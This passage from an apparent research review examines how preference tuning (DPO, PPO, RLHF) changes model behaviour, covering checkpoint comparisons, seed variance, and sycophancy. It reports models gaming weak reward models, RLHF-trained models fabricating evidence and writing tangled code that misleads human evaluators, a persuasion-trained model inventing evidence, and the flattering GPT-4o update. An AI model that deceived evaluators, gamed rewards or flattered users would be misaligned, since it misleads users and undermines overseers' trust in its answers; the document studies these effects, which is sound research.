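Effects can also depend on the base model. Ivison and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B, using Tülu 2's SFT data and UltraFeedback. The reasoning score rose on the Llama 2 model, from 47.8 after SFT to 50.9 with DPO and 52.0 with PPO, but fell on the Llama 3 model, from 58.6 to 56.2 with DPO and 57.0 with PPO. PPO had the higher overall average on both models (64.9 against 64.1 on Llama 3), although Ivison and colleagues write in one sentence that DPO did better.

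A suite called Archangel covers more base models. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained four Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and three LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. They trained each model with several methods on the same mix of three public datasets of human feedback. One method was their own, KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad and doesn't need pairs of answers. The public release has 56 models, made by applying eight methods to each of the seven base models (Ethayarajh, *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*).

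GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the datasets. Preference training gave virtually no improvement over SFT in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The differences between methods became statistically significant only at 13 billion and above.

This seems to conflict with AlpacaFarm, where PPO gained 11 points on the same LLaMA 7B. Differences in design may explain why. In Archangel, the SFT examples were a subset of the preferred answers in the preference data, so the SFT checkpoint had already learned much of what preference training rewards. Ethayarajh and colleagues say the gains would probably be larger if the two kinds of data were less alike. In AlpacaFarm, the preference pairs were the SFT model's own answers, and the PPO models could try new answers during training. Even with the same base model, the size of the preference effect depends on what the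 model has already learned from SFT.

Archangel's PPO models also differ from usual RLHF models because they were trained without a reward model. To keep training stable and comparable with the other methods, the team used fixed answers and gave a reward of +1 to the preferred answer and −1 to the other. This method matched DPO at every size except 30 billion parameters. The models can't be used to study the effect of reward models, though their files still carry the PPO label, as in Hugging Face's *archangel ppo pythia1 4b*.

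### Why one training run is a sample of one

Training with the same recipe but a different random seed gives a different model. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, which the software uses to shuffle the examples, set some starting weights and, in reinforcement learning, sample the answers that the model learns from.

The measured difference between two checkpoints can be written as

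$$D = \delta + u + e,$$

where $\delta$ is the average effect of the recipe, $u$ is the luck of this training run and $e$ is the error from testing on a limited number of prompts. More prompts shrink $e$ but leave $u$ unchanged. Suppose a preference stage raises some fault by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. Even with unlimited prompts, about one run in eleven would show the fault falling. If researchers averaged four runs, this would happen about once in 260 attempts.

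Most published series have one run per stage, so outsiders cannot estimate $u$. One set of models was designed to measure it. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an early OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained SFT, reward and PPO models at three Pythia sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters), each with four seeds, and published the checkpoints. They used 116,722 posts with human summaries for SFT and 92,858 human comparisons for the reward models.

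The reward models' accuracy at predicting people's choices varied little between seeds. It was 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% at the three sizes, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points. On one small subset of comparisons about news articles, though, the standard deviation at the smallest size was 14 points, so a narrow test can be unreliable even when the overall score is steady.

The PPO stage was much less predictable at 1 billion parameters. In two runs, the model moved unusually far from its SFT checkpoint and learned to write summaries with the words run together. GPT-3.5 preferred these models' summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best 6.9B model. Both runs scored higher than the others on the RLHF objective, so the training worked as designed and exploited a weak reward model. A researcher who happened to get one of these checkpoints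 would have measured a training failure instead of the usual effect of RLHF at that size.

A finding is also more convincing when it holds across repeated runs. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models on the same comparisons, in the same order, and calculated the implied reward from the log-ratio of the models before and after DPO. At all three sizes and with all four seeds, this implied reward predicted people's choices less accurately than an ordinary reward model did. Researchers who use the log-ratio to infer what raters preferred should expect to lose some accuracy, even with the right reference model.

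*Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that adding mathematics and coding prompts to PPO training barely changed the 13B model's average score (62.8 to 62.4) but lowered Llama 3 8B's from 65.8 to 58.9, below the SFT checkpoint. Llama 3 8B's reasoning score fell by 20 points. The extra prompts may have harmed this model, or a single run may have gone wrong. Readers cannot tell which, because the results table gives one score for each combination, with no repeats.

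### What grids cost, and what has followed them

A full grid needs a training run for every combination, and repeating each with four seeds quadruples the number. Researchers have kept this manageable by using small models and short training. Apart from the 70B reward models that Ivison and colleagues trained, the largest model in these four sets has 30 billion parameters, and most have 13 billion or fewer. Most of AlpacaFarm's methods took less than two hours to train on one machine with eight GPUs. AlpacaFarm's instructions are simple and single-turn, and the Pythia models in the summarisation study were trained only for that task. Pythia and LLaMA also predate current forms of mid-training on instruction-style text.

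The main results for the four sets cover win rates, summaries and general benchmarks, but not sycophancy. Researchers can still run new tests on the weights, but these models would probably lack any agreeable habit that appears only in large models or long conversations.

More recent experiments often keep the one-factor design but not the grid. In 2026, several groups re-ran a single stage of OLMo's training from a published checkpoint with something changed. They could use a current model and recent data, but they usually studied only one or two base models.

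The same design works for supervised data. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock fine-tuned models on otherwise identical data with and without 2,000 news texts, each correctly labelled as written by a person or an AI. The added examples improved the models' judgements of newspaper articles and textbook summaries but worsened their judgements of chat messages, where the models tended to rate human messages as more likely to be AI-written than AI messages. Only a control run could show that such a small addition had caused both changes. A researcher could test a suspect set of preference pairs the same way, by including it in one DPO run and leaving it out of another.

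### Repeating a comparison across lineages

Researchers who can't afford new training runs can measure the same before-and-after difference in many published lineages. This tests whether the effect holds when the developer, base model and data all change, whereas repeating one recipe with different seeds tests whether that recipe reliably has an effect. The variation between lineages already includes the random variation between training runs.

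*Coopshift*, from October 2026, does this with 21 checkpoints from seven lineages. Copies of one checkpoint play each other for 200 rounds in games where a player's own gain conflicts with the group's. In a public goods game, for example, each player either keeps a point or puts it into a pool that grows and is then shared equally. The researchers run each game twice, showing players the last 2 rounds in one run and the last 40 in the other. The table gives the change in cooperation from the 2-round run to the 40-round run, in percentage points, averaged over six games.

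| Lineage | Base | After SFT | After the later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2 7B | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Mean | −1.2 | −8.1 | −10.9 |

A longer history lowers cooperation by about 1 point in base models, 8 points after SFT and 11 points after the later stage. At both post-trained stages, the decline is larger than in the base model for six of the seven lineages, all but InternLM2.

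Suppose post-training had no systematic effect, so that each lineage was equally likely to go either way. Seven lineages can then fall out in $2^7 = 128$ equally likely ways. In one of these all seven show a larger decline, and in seven of them exactly six do. The probability of six or more is therefore

$$\frac{1 + 7}{128} = \frac{8}{128} \approx 0.06.$$

If a smaller decline in six lineages would have seemed just as interesting, the probability doubles to about 0.12. The count ignores the sizes of the changes, most of which are large. A calculation that includes them gives a 95% interval of roughly −13.7 to −0.2 points for the extra decline after SFT, which only just excludes zero. The two counts of six out of seven aren't independent evidence, because both use the same base models and each later checkpoint descends from the SFT one.

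These calculations treat the lineages as independent, but they are not. Ai2 trained both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and Hugging Face trained both SmolLM2 and Zephyr. Tülu 3 and Zephyr were both trained on versions of UltraFeedback. Qwen 3 32B generated many of the preferred answers for OLMo 3, and Nemotron-Cascade starts from a Qwen 3 base model. If each developer's two lineages counted as one, four of five units would be in the expected direction, and the probability of getting at least four by chance would be 6/32, or about 0.19. That is probably too high, since the paired lineages have different base models, but 0.06 is too low.

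In the public goods game with 40 visible rounds, the base models of SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3 contributed at least 98% of the time whatever the payoffs. These models may not be responding to the game, in which case a longer history would not affect them either. Part of the increase after SFT may therefore come from models starting to use the information in the prompt. The base models of InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade do respond, as their declines show.

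Comparing the SFT checkpoint with the later one avoids this problem and comes closer to isolating the preference step. The extra decline averages only 2.8 points, with a 95% interval for the change of roughly −6.9 to +1.2. It again appears in six of seven lineages, with OLMo 3 now the exception. Leaving out DeepSeekMath, whose later stage was neither DPO nor RLHF, gives five of six and an average of 2.6 points. This is weak evidence that preference tuning adds to the effect, and most of the total increase had already appeared after SFT.

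The averages also hide opposite results. In the public goods game with 40 visible rounds, contributions rose by about 35 points from SFT to DPO in Zephyr and fell by about 8 points in Tülu 3. A study of either lineage alone would have suggested a clear but misleading effect of DPO on cooperation.

The most consistent result for the later stage comes from a game in which one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone but gives up some of their own payoff. When the models made a single decision, the later checkpoints volunteered 2.7 points more often than the SFT checkpoints. In repeated play, they volunteered 7.3 points less often. The shift between the two settings went in the same direction in all seven lineages. If each lineage's direction were random, all seven would agree, whether up or down, with a probability of 1 in 64. But the researchers tested seven games, so the chance of seeing this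 agreement in at least one of them is about 10%.

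## Can these series show that human raters were exploited?

The comparisons so far measure what models do, but the claim that preference tuning exploits its raters is also about what people believe. If it is true, people approve more wrong answers after tuning than they did before. Testing this requires checkpoints from just before and just after the preference stage, questions with known correct answers, and human judges who do not know which checkpoint wrote each answer.

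Human approval alone is not enough to show that raters were exploited. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to play the assistant, and crowdworkers preferred the team's RLHF model to the writers about 57% of the time. The team mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as helpful, and it did not focus on honesty. The model's answers may have been better or only more appealing, and a win rate is not enough to tell which.

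The relevant measure is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people approve. It can rise even if no answer becomes more convincing. Suppose a model gets 40 questions wrong, 20 with obvious errors that people approve 10% of the time and 20 with subtle errors that they approve 60% of the time. The false-positive rate is 35%. If training corrects all the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones unchanged, the rate rises to 60%, although the model has only improved. Comparing the two checkpoints on questions that both got wrong avoids this problem.

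People may also become more lenient towards everything a fluent model writes, right or wrong, so a study needs to include correct answers as well as incorrect ones. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tests model judges instead of people. It uses 96 incorrect and 84 correct candidate answers to separate changes in how strict a judge is from changes in its ability to tell right from wrong.

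### An experiment with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study that meets these requirements. It distinguishes three rewards: whether the answer is correct, how a person with limited time judges it, and the automatic score that RLHF trains against. If the automatic score has the same weaknesses as human judgment, training against it can raise the other two by different amounts.

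The team used two tasks with known answers. The first came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The second came from APPS, a benchmark in which the model wrote a Python program that counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's tests (34 on average).

For the reading task, the team trained two models, each against a different reward model. They fitted the task-specific reward model to people's judgements of answers and arguments about the same kind of question, and the general one to 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This score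 had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators' verdicts.

The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming on a few hundred to a few thousand examples. These fine-tuned models were the starting checkpoints for PPO.

The evaluators were 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork for the reading task and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering for the programming task. The team had hired more people and dropped those who did badly in training, including some who simply agreed with the model. Evaluators on the reading task got the passage and 3 minutes per answer. Those on the programming task got 10 minutes and could run the code on their own test cases. Each evaluator saw a question only once, did not know which model had answered it, and earned more money for correct verdicts.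 An answer counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident in it.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

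Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last row covers only questions that both models got wrong.

The first two rows are enough to check for leniency. If correctness did not change while approval rose by $A$ points and the raters' error rate by $E$ points, then approved wrong answers grew by $(A+E)/2$ points as a share of all answers, and approved correct ones by $(A-E)/2$. Per hundred answers, this gives about 11 more wrong answers approved and 5 fewer correct ones for the task-specific reward, 8 more wrong and 1 more correct for the general reward, and 14 more wrong and no change in correct ones for programming. Nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers, so general leniency does not explain the result.

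Chance is an unlikely explanation for the reading results. Both models got about 100 of the sampled questions wrong, which puts the standard error of each rise in false positives at about 7 points if one person judged each answer. The error rate rose for 71% of readers with one reward and 76% with the other, with a p-value of 0.003 in both cases. In programming it rose for 90% of evaluators, but there were only 10 of them and the p-value was 0.049. Evaluators also put no less effort into judging the tuned models. They used the full three minutes on the reading task whichever model had answered, and spent slightly longer on programs from the tuned model (558 seconds against 540).

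Wen and colleagues also looked at how the answers misled people. On the reading task, the models made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but the tuned model's was more believable. It once invented economic statistics about open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Its arguments also contradicted themselves less often. The tuned programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which led evaluators to rely on their own simple tests. One of its programs passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

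As a control, the team repeated the training with correctness as the reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose much less than with the original reward. The models therefore became misleading because wrong answers could earn the original reward, not because of PPO by itself.

Because the team trained its own pairs, it knew that only PPO separated the two checkpoints, and it could change the reward and train again. No published product series offers this. But the models were small, had learned one task each from very little supervised data, and were trained only once with each reward. Deployed assistants go through much broader post-training, often including rewards based on automated checks. The programming model's reward came from a rule that imitates human testing, so only the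 reading results involve a reward fitted to human judgements.

### What the trained model and its reward model could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, challenge the reading results in particular. While trying to extend the study, they found that each of their re-trained models gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The SFT checkpoint that Wen and colleagues published already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

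A possible reason is that the published code cut each passage to 482 tokens before the model saw it. When Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models saw only the question, the options and the answer with its argument, so they could reward an argument that sounded right but could not check it against the passage.

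The challengers then repeated the general-reward experiment, giving both models the full passage. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer inputs, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO, whereas in the original experiment it fell from roughly 52% to 50%.

The missing text greatly affects accuracy, but it does not fully explain the original result. Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and the reasoning step but went back to cutting the passages short for the trained model and hiding them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. Something about Llama 2 or the original prompts must have contributed. The team had the computing budget for only a few runs, each taking about three days on eight GPUs, so they did not find out what.

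In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense programs, one of the traits that misled evaluators. The challengers did not re-run this task or the task-specific reward.

They did not repeat the human study either, so the finding that people approved more wrong answers still stands for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. It is less clear how far it applies to ordinary RLHF. Wen and colleagues replied that they restricted information by design, since raters under time pressure cannot check everything. That is true of some rating work, but it does not justify hiding most of the passage from the model being trained. A model that cannot find the right answer can increase its reward mainly by sounding right. The reading results are therefore good evidence that RLHF can teach a model to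 mislead people when neither it nor its reward model has access to the facts, but weak evidence about how often this happens when both do.

Chandna and colleagues accept the general argument that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has happened in production systems optimised for user feedback, of which OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is a well-known example, but they consider feedback from hired annotators a different case.

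The October 2026 experiment in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* uses no human raters in training or testing. A model plays a prosecutor in 1,221 games, each with a fixed set of evidence, and is rewarded for how far it moves a simulated juror towards conviction over three rounds. Training increased the use of misaligned strategies, which include fabricating evidence, especially when the juror was harder to persuade. This shows what a model does when it is rewarded only for persuading the listener. Human raters who compare answers usually have some interest in the truth, so their judgements may reward such strategies less.

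### Which published series could support such a study?

In most of the recent open series, no person judged the preference pairs. Researchers could give the SFT and DPO checkpoints of such a series questions with known answers and test whether people approve the DPO checkpoint's wrong answers more often than the SFT checkpoint's. A higher approval rate would show that the training made wrong answers more convincing to people, but it would not show that the training exploited human raters, because there were none.

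A model judge can't replace the missing human raters either. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's choices with those of reward models and language-model judges, using pairs of answers in which one had been altered to add a bias such as length, vagueness or flattery. The language-model judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A series trained on such judgements could become more flattering than human raters would have made it. Researchers can use these series to test whether training exploited the model judge. They would ask GPT-4o to mark Tülu 3's SFT and DPO answers, check its marks against known solutions, and count the errors it missed at each stage.

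Llama 2-Chat was trained on human preferences, but its SFT checkpoint isn't public. Outsiders would have to compare it with the base model, so any change would include the effect of SFT. Some older research models were trained on human preferences and come with an SFT checkpoint and public preference data.

| Models | Base model | Source of the preferences | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | LLaMA 7B | Crowdworkers | One training run per method |
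| Beaver | LLaMA 7B | Crowdworkers | Trained for harmlessness as well as helpfulness |
| Archangel | Pythia and LLaMA, up to 30B | Public human-feedback datasets | Models did not learn from judgements of their own answers |
| Summarisation models with four seeds | Pythia, up to 6.9B | People comparing summaries | They only summarise, and summaries have no single correct answer |
| OpenAssistant | LLaMA 30B | Volunteers' ratings | Uncertain parent checkpoint |

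Beaver, from a research group at Peking University, is the closest to a complete product series. PKU-Alignment's *Beaver Model Card* links three successive RLHF versions, the preference dataset, a reward model for helpfulness and a "cost model" for harm. It also names the SFT model behind them, whose weights are public as PKU-Alignment's *alpaca-7b-reproduced*. That model was trained on the Alpaca dataset, whose answers came from an OpenAI model, so it may already have inherited some preferences.

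For Beaver, *Safe RLHF* (2023) had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Their agreement was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. People also compared the SFT model with the three Beaver versions on the same two qualities, but the results do not show whether people approved more errors. The published dataset also needs checking, because PKU-Alignment later used labels made jointly by people and AI models.

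*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) released 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. The project also published an SFT model and an RLHF model, both with 30 billion parameters. The RLHF model's page explains how to rebuild its weights from Meta's but does not name the SFT checkpoint from which training started. Researchers would need to identify that checkpoint before attributing any difference between the two models to RLHF.

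### A study that researchers could run now

AlpacaFarm is the best starting point because it includes two models trained from the same SFT checkpoint, one with PPO on crowdworkers' judgements and the other on GPT-4's. If only the first made people approve more errors, the human judgements would be the likely cause. If both did, the cause could be something that people and GPT-4 both reward, such as longer answers. Beaver's SFT model and first RLHF version could be a second lineage.

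The questions should be short, because the original LLaMA models read at most 2,048 tokens and QuALITY's passages would again have to be cut. Two-option questions in fields such as medicine or law would work if the evaluators are not experts and cannot look up the answer. Each checkpoint would pick an option and argue for it, using the same prompt template and a length limit high enough that no argument is cut off.

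Human judges would then see a random mix of answers from all checkpoints, half correct and half wrong. They would have 3 minutes per answer and be paid for accuracy. No judge should see a question twice, and each should get the same number of answers from every checkpoint, so that a lenient judge raises all the approval rates together. An automatic detector is not a safe replacement for the judges. Wen and colleagues tried a kind of probe that finds deliberately planted faults in programs almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on their RLHF model.

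The number of wrong answers needed from each checkpoint depends on the size of the expected rise. To detect a rise from $p_0$ to $p_1$ four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}.$$

| Wrong answers approved, before and after | Wrong answers needed per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 41.0% → 65.1% (reading, task-specific reward) | 64 |
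| 29.6% → 47.9% (programming) | 108 |
| 41% → 51% | 386 |
| 41% → 46% | 1,538 |

The first two rows use Wen and colleagues' results. The problems in their training set-up probably enlarged these effects, so a new study should plan for an effect of 10 points or less.

The main result should be the change in approval of wrong answers minus the change in approval of correct ones,

$$D = (w_{\text{after}} - w_{\text{before}}) - (r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}),$$

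where $w$ and $r$ are the shares of wrong and correct answers that people approve. If both shares rose by 10 points, $D$ would be zero and the judges would only have become more lenient. If $w$ rose from 41% to 51% while $r$ stayed at 70%, $D$ would be 10 points and wrong answers would have become harder to spot. Detecting that takes more data than detecting the rise in $w$ alone, about 715 wrong and 715 correct answers per checkpoint.

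For one pair of checkpoints, this makes 2,860 judgements. At 3 minutes each, they would take 143 hours, about as long as Wen and colleagues' whole human study. They would cost $4,290 to $8,580 at the $1.50 to $3 that Wen and colleagues paid per reading judgement. Adding AlpacaFarm's GPT-4-trained model would increase the time and cost by half. If the models are right about half the time, researchers would need 1,430 to 2,860 questions to find enough that both checkpoints got right or both got wrong, depending on how often the two agree.

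The report should also give each checkpoint's accuracy, the average length of its answers, and the same comparison for pairs of answers of similar length. AlpacaFarm's answers more than doubled in length during PPO, and people with 3 minutes may approve a long argument because they cannot finish checking it. For Beaver, researchers could also score the same answers with the published reward model. If it gave higher scores to the wrong answers that people approved, that would connect the training signal to the mistakes.

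Even a clear result would describe two small models from 2023. Bai and colleagues found that, on standard tests with no worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the accuracy of their small models but raised that of their 13B and 52B models, and they warn against extrapolating from small models. A newer pair would require some training. Researchers could start from Tülu 3's 8B SFT checkpoint, collect people's and GPT-4o's preferences on the same answers, and run DPO once on each set. Ai2's own run cost about $160, so eight runs, with four seeds of each version, would cost about $1,280 in computing. Llama 3.1, the base of Tülu 3, can also read QuALITY's passages in full, so the researchers could repeat the original reading task without cutting the text.

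## What can outsiders learn about models whose earlier checkpoints are not released?

Most people use assistants from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to the finished model and keep its weights private. Outsiders can send prompts and read the answers, but they rarely have an earlier checkpoint for comparison. This is why a disagreement about sycophancy that began in 2022 is still unresolved.

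### Anthropic's checkpoints against OpenAI's

Perez and colleagues ran their opinion test on Anthropic's internal checkpoints for *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In one question, a user called Alice says she works on natural language processing and rejects the claim that most recent research on generating text is on the wrong track. She then asks whether the assistant agrees with the claim. Larger models sided with the user far more often. The number of RLHF steps made little difference, and large models agreed strongly with the user even at zero steps, before RLHF.

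Perez and colleagues thought base models might learn this from the internet, where people with similar views often talk to each other. The blogger nostalgebraist found the result startling, because nothing in a base model's prompt indicates that the assistant shares Alice's opinions.

In 2023, nostalgebraist asked OpenAI's models the NLP questions and published the results in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*. The table shows the average probability of the answer that agrees with the user, where 50% is neutral.

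| OpenAI base model | First prompt | Prompt ending changed to match Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| davinci-002 | 53.5% | 52.6% |

Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, then ran the test on GPT-4's base model and reported a score of 56.7% on 1,000 questions. The sycophantic leaning was slight in every OpenAI base model tested and hardly grew with model size. Two of OpenAI's instruction-trained models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

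The difference in scoring probably doesn't explain why the two sets of results differed. Anthropic's team had counted the questions on which the agreeing answer was more probable, while nostalgebraist had averaged the probabilities. A model that always gave the agreeing answer a probability of 55% would score 55% by averaging and 100% by counting. But when nostalgebraist switched to counting, the results were very similar to the earlier ones.

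A reader suggested that Anthropic's zero-step checkpoint was not really a base model. Bai and colleagues had first trained their model to behave as if its prompt contained 14 example conversations, each with a polite and helpful assistant. Perez replied that his team had not used this step.

Evidence from other developers is mixed. According to Yao and colleagues, Wei and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in base versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters, and it increased with model size. The open base models that Yang and colleagues tested sided with the user about 72% of the time. However, that figure averages results across NLP, philosophy and politics, and a model judged the written answers.

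Yao and colleagues distinguish between a claim in the prompt and a later objection, but that distinction does not explain the different results, because both tests used the same kind of question. The remaining possible explanations are the companies' pretraining data and an unnoticed difference between the tests. To find out which is responsible, an outsider would need to run the same script on both companies' checkpoints, but Anthropic has never released its own.

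### How outsiders lost OpenAI's base models

Outsiders can no longer repeat the OpenAI half of the comparison either. For several years OpenAI sold access to base models through its API, the interface programs use to send prompts to its models. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

| Model | Kind | End of general access |
|---|---|---|
| ada, babbage, curie, davinci | GPT-3 base models | January 4, 2024 |
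| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 base model | March 23, 2023 |
| text-davinci-001, -002 and -003 | Instruction-trained models | January 4, 2024 |
| GPT-4's base model | Base model | Never generally available |
| babbage-002, davinci-002 | Replacement base models | September 28, 2026 |

The most useful of these models for studying post-training was code-davinci-002, because OpenAI built text-davinci-002 from it. Comparing davinci with text-davinci-002 therefore measures a change of base model as well as the effect of post-training. nostalgebraist's comparison did not include code-davinci-002, and OpenAI had removed it from the API by the time a reader asked for it.

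OpenAI trained both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 to follow instructions using a method it called FeedME, a form of supervised fine-tuning on data that included model answers given top marks by human raters. Yet text-davinci-002 was much more sycophantic. The method alone cannot explain the difference, and outsiders could not separate the effects of the base model, the data and the raters.

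When researchers protested the loss of code-davinci-002, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered a compromise in which the company would approve access case by case. Some people then used the model through others who had access. *Researchers and writers can apply for proxy access*, a forum post, invited AI safety researchers and creative writers to do this.

Access to GPT-4's base model was narrower still. In the forum thread *Impressions from base GPT-4*, the original poster noted that access was hard to get, though some people had it. One of them, who writes as janus, described the model's behaviour in general terms while waiting for OpenAI's permission to share its outputs. Under such conditions, researchers doing a before-and-after study could publish a percentage but perhaps not the answers used to calculate it.

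OpenAI gave practical reasons for the retirements. Its *GPT-4 API general availability* (2023) said the company was investing more in its chat interface and making better use of its computing capacity. It had no plans to release new models publicly on the older interface that served base models. In September 2025, OpenAI announced the end of babbage-002 and davinci-002, citing declining usage. Microsoft's *Legacy models* dates their retirement from its Azure cloud service, which sells OpenAI's models, to January 27, 2025.

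OpenAI recommended replacing the two base models with gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5-mini, both post-trained assistants. These suit a business that wants text written, but not a researcher who needs a model without post-training. *OpenAI API models*, a volunteer-maintained list on endoflife.date, gives September 28, 2026 as the base models' shutdown date and lists no other base model in service.

Even while it was available, davinci-002 was a poor "before" checkpoint for current products. OpenAI's *davinci-002* describes the model as a replacement for two GPT-3 base models, with knowledge up to September 2021, and does not identify it as the parent of any assistant. The model was mainly useful because outsiders could fine-tune it on their own data until October 28, 2024, which let them create an "after" model that differed from an OpenAI base in a known way.

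OpenAI is also ending self-serve fine-tuning of its finished models. Since May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model through its self-serve platform cannot begin, and existing customers lose the ability to start new jobs on January 6, 2027. Fine-tuning a finished assistant on chosen preference data could show how easily more training of that kind changes the model, but not what OpenAI's own preference training had done.

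### GPT-4's calibration

Outsiders know some before-and-after facts about closed models because the developers reported them. When OpenAI announced *GPT-4* in March 2023, it said that the base model was highly calibrated and that post-training had reduced its calibration.

A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the questions where it gives its answer a probability of 70%. Researchers often measure the mismatch by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence and calculating

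$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a base model answers 100 questions with 70% confidence and gets 70 right, so its error is zero. After post-training it gets 72 right but is 95% confident on all of them. Its error is now 23 points, although it knows slightly more.

Outsiders with access to token probabilities could measure the calibration error of the finished GPT-4, but only someone with the base model could show that post-training had caused it. OpenAI's finding covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of RLHF. A test of whether raters caused the error by rewarding confidence would need to separate the two.

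Model series with published checkpoints give partial evidence about models without them. Yao and colleagues found that the gap between a model's first and second choices grew at every stage in OLMo 2. In Tülu 3 it grew through SFT and DPO, then levelled off. The released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. This fits OpenAI's report and suggests that more than one stage contributes to overconfidence, though Yao and colleagues measured how firmly models held their answers, not calibration itself.

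### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it had become excessively flattering. The company restored an earlier version within days and published two explanations. This is the best-known case of a developer blaming user feedback for sycophancy in a product.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had meant to improve the model's default personality and had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, thought this account rather thin and welcomed OpenAI's longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

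The second account describes several changes made together, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose that for some kind of question the primary reward is 0.3 higher for a candid answer than for a flattering one, while the thumbs reward is 0.5 higher for the flattering one. If training adds the two, with weight $w$ on the thumbs reward, the candid answer's advantage is $0.3 - 0.5w$. The ideal RLHF solution with $\beta = 0.1$ then multiplies the odds of the candid answer over the flattering one by $\exp\big((0.3 - 0.5w)/0.1\big)$.

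| Weight on the thumbs reward | Candid answer's advantage | Its odds are multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3 | 20 |
| 0.4 | +0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.37 |

At a weight of 0.4, training still favours the candid answer. If two further changes each reduced its lead by 0.08, it would stay ahead after either change alone but fall behind after both. A developer who tested the changes separately would not see this reversal.

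OpenAI's tests before launch were not designed to detect sycophancy. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter report on the sycophantic update, OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem, and the company had asked its testers to look at tone and style without mentioning sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried the new version, had good results. Those tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was judging the update by a measure similar to a reward used to train it.

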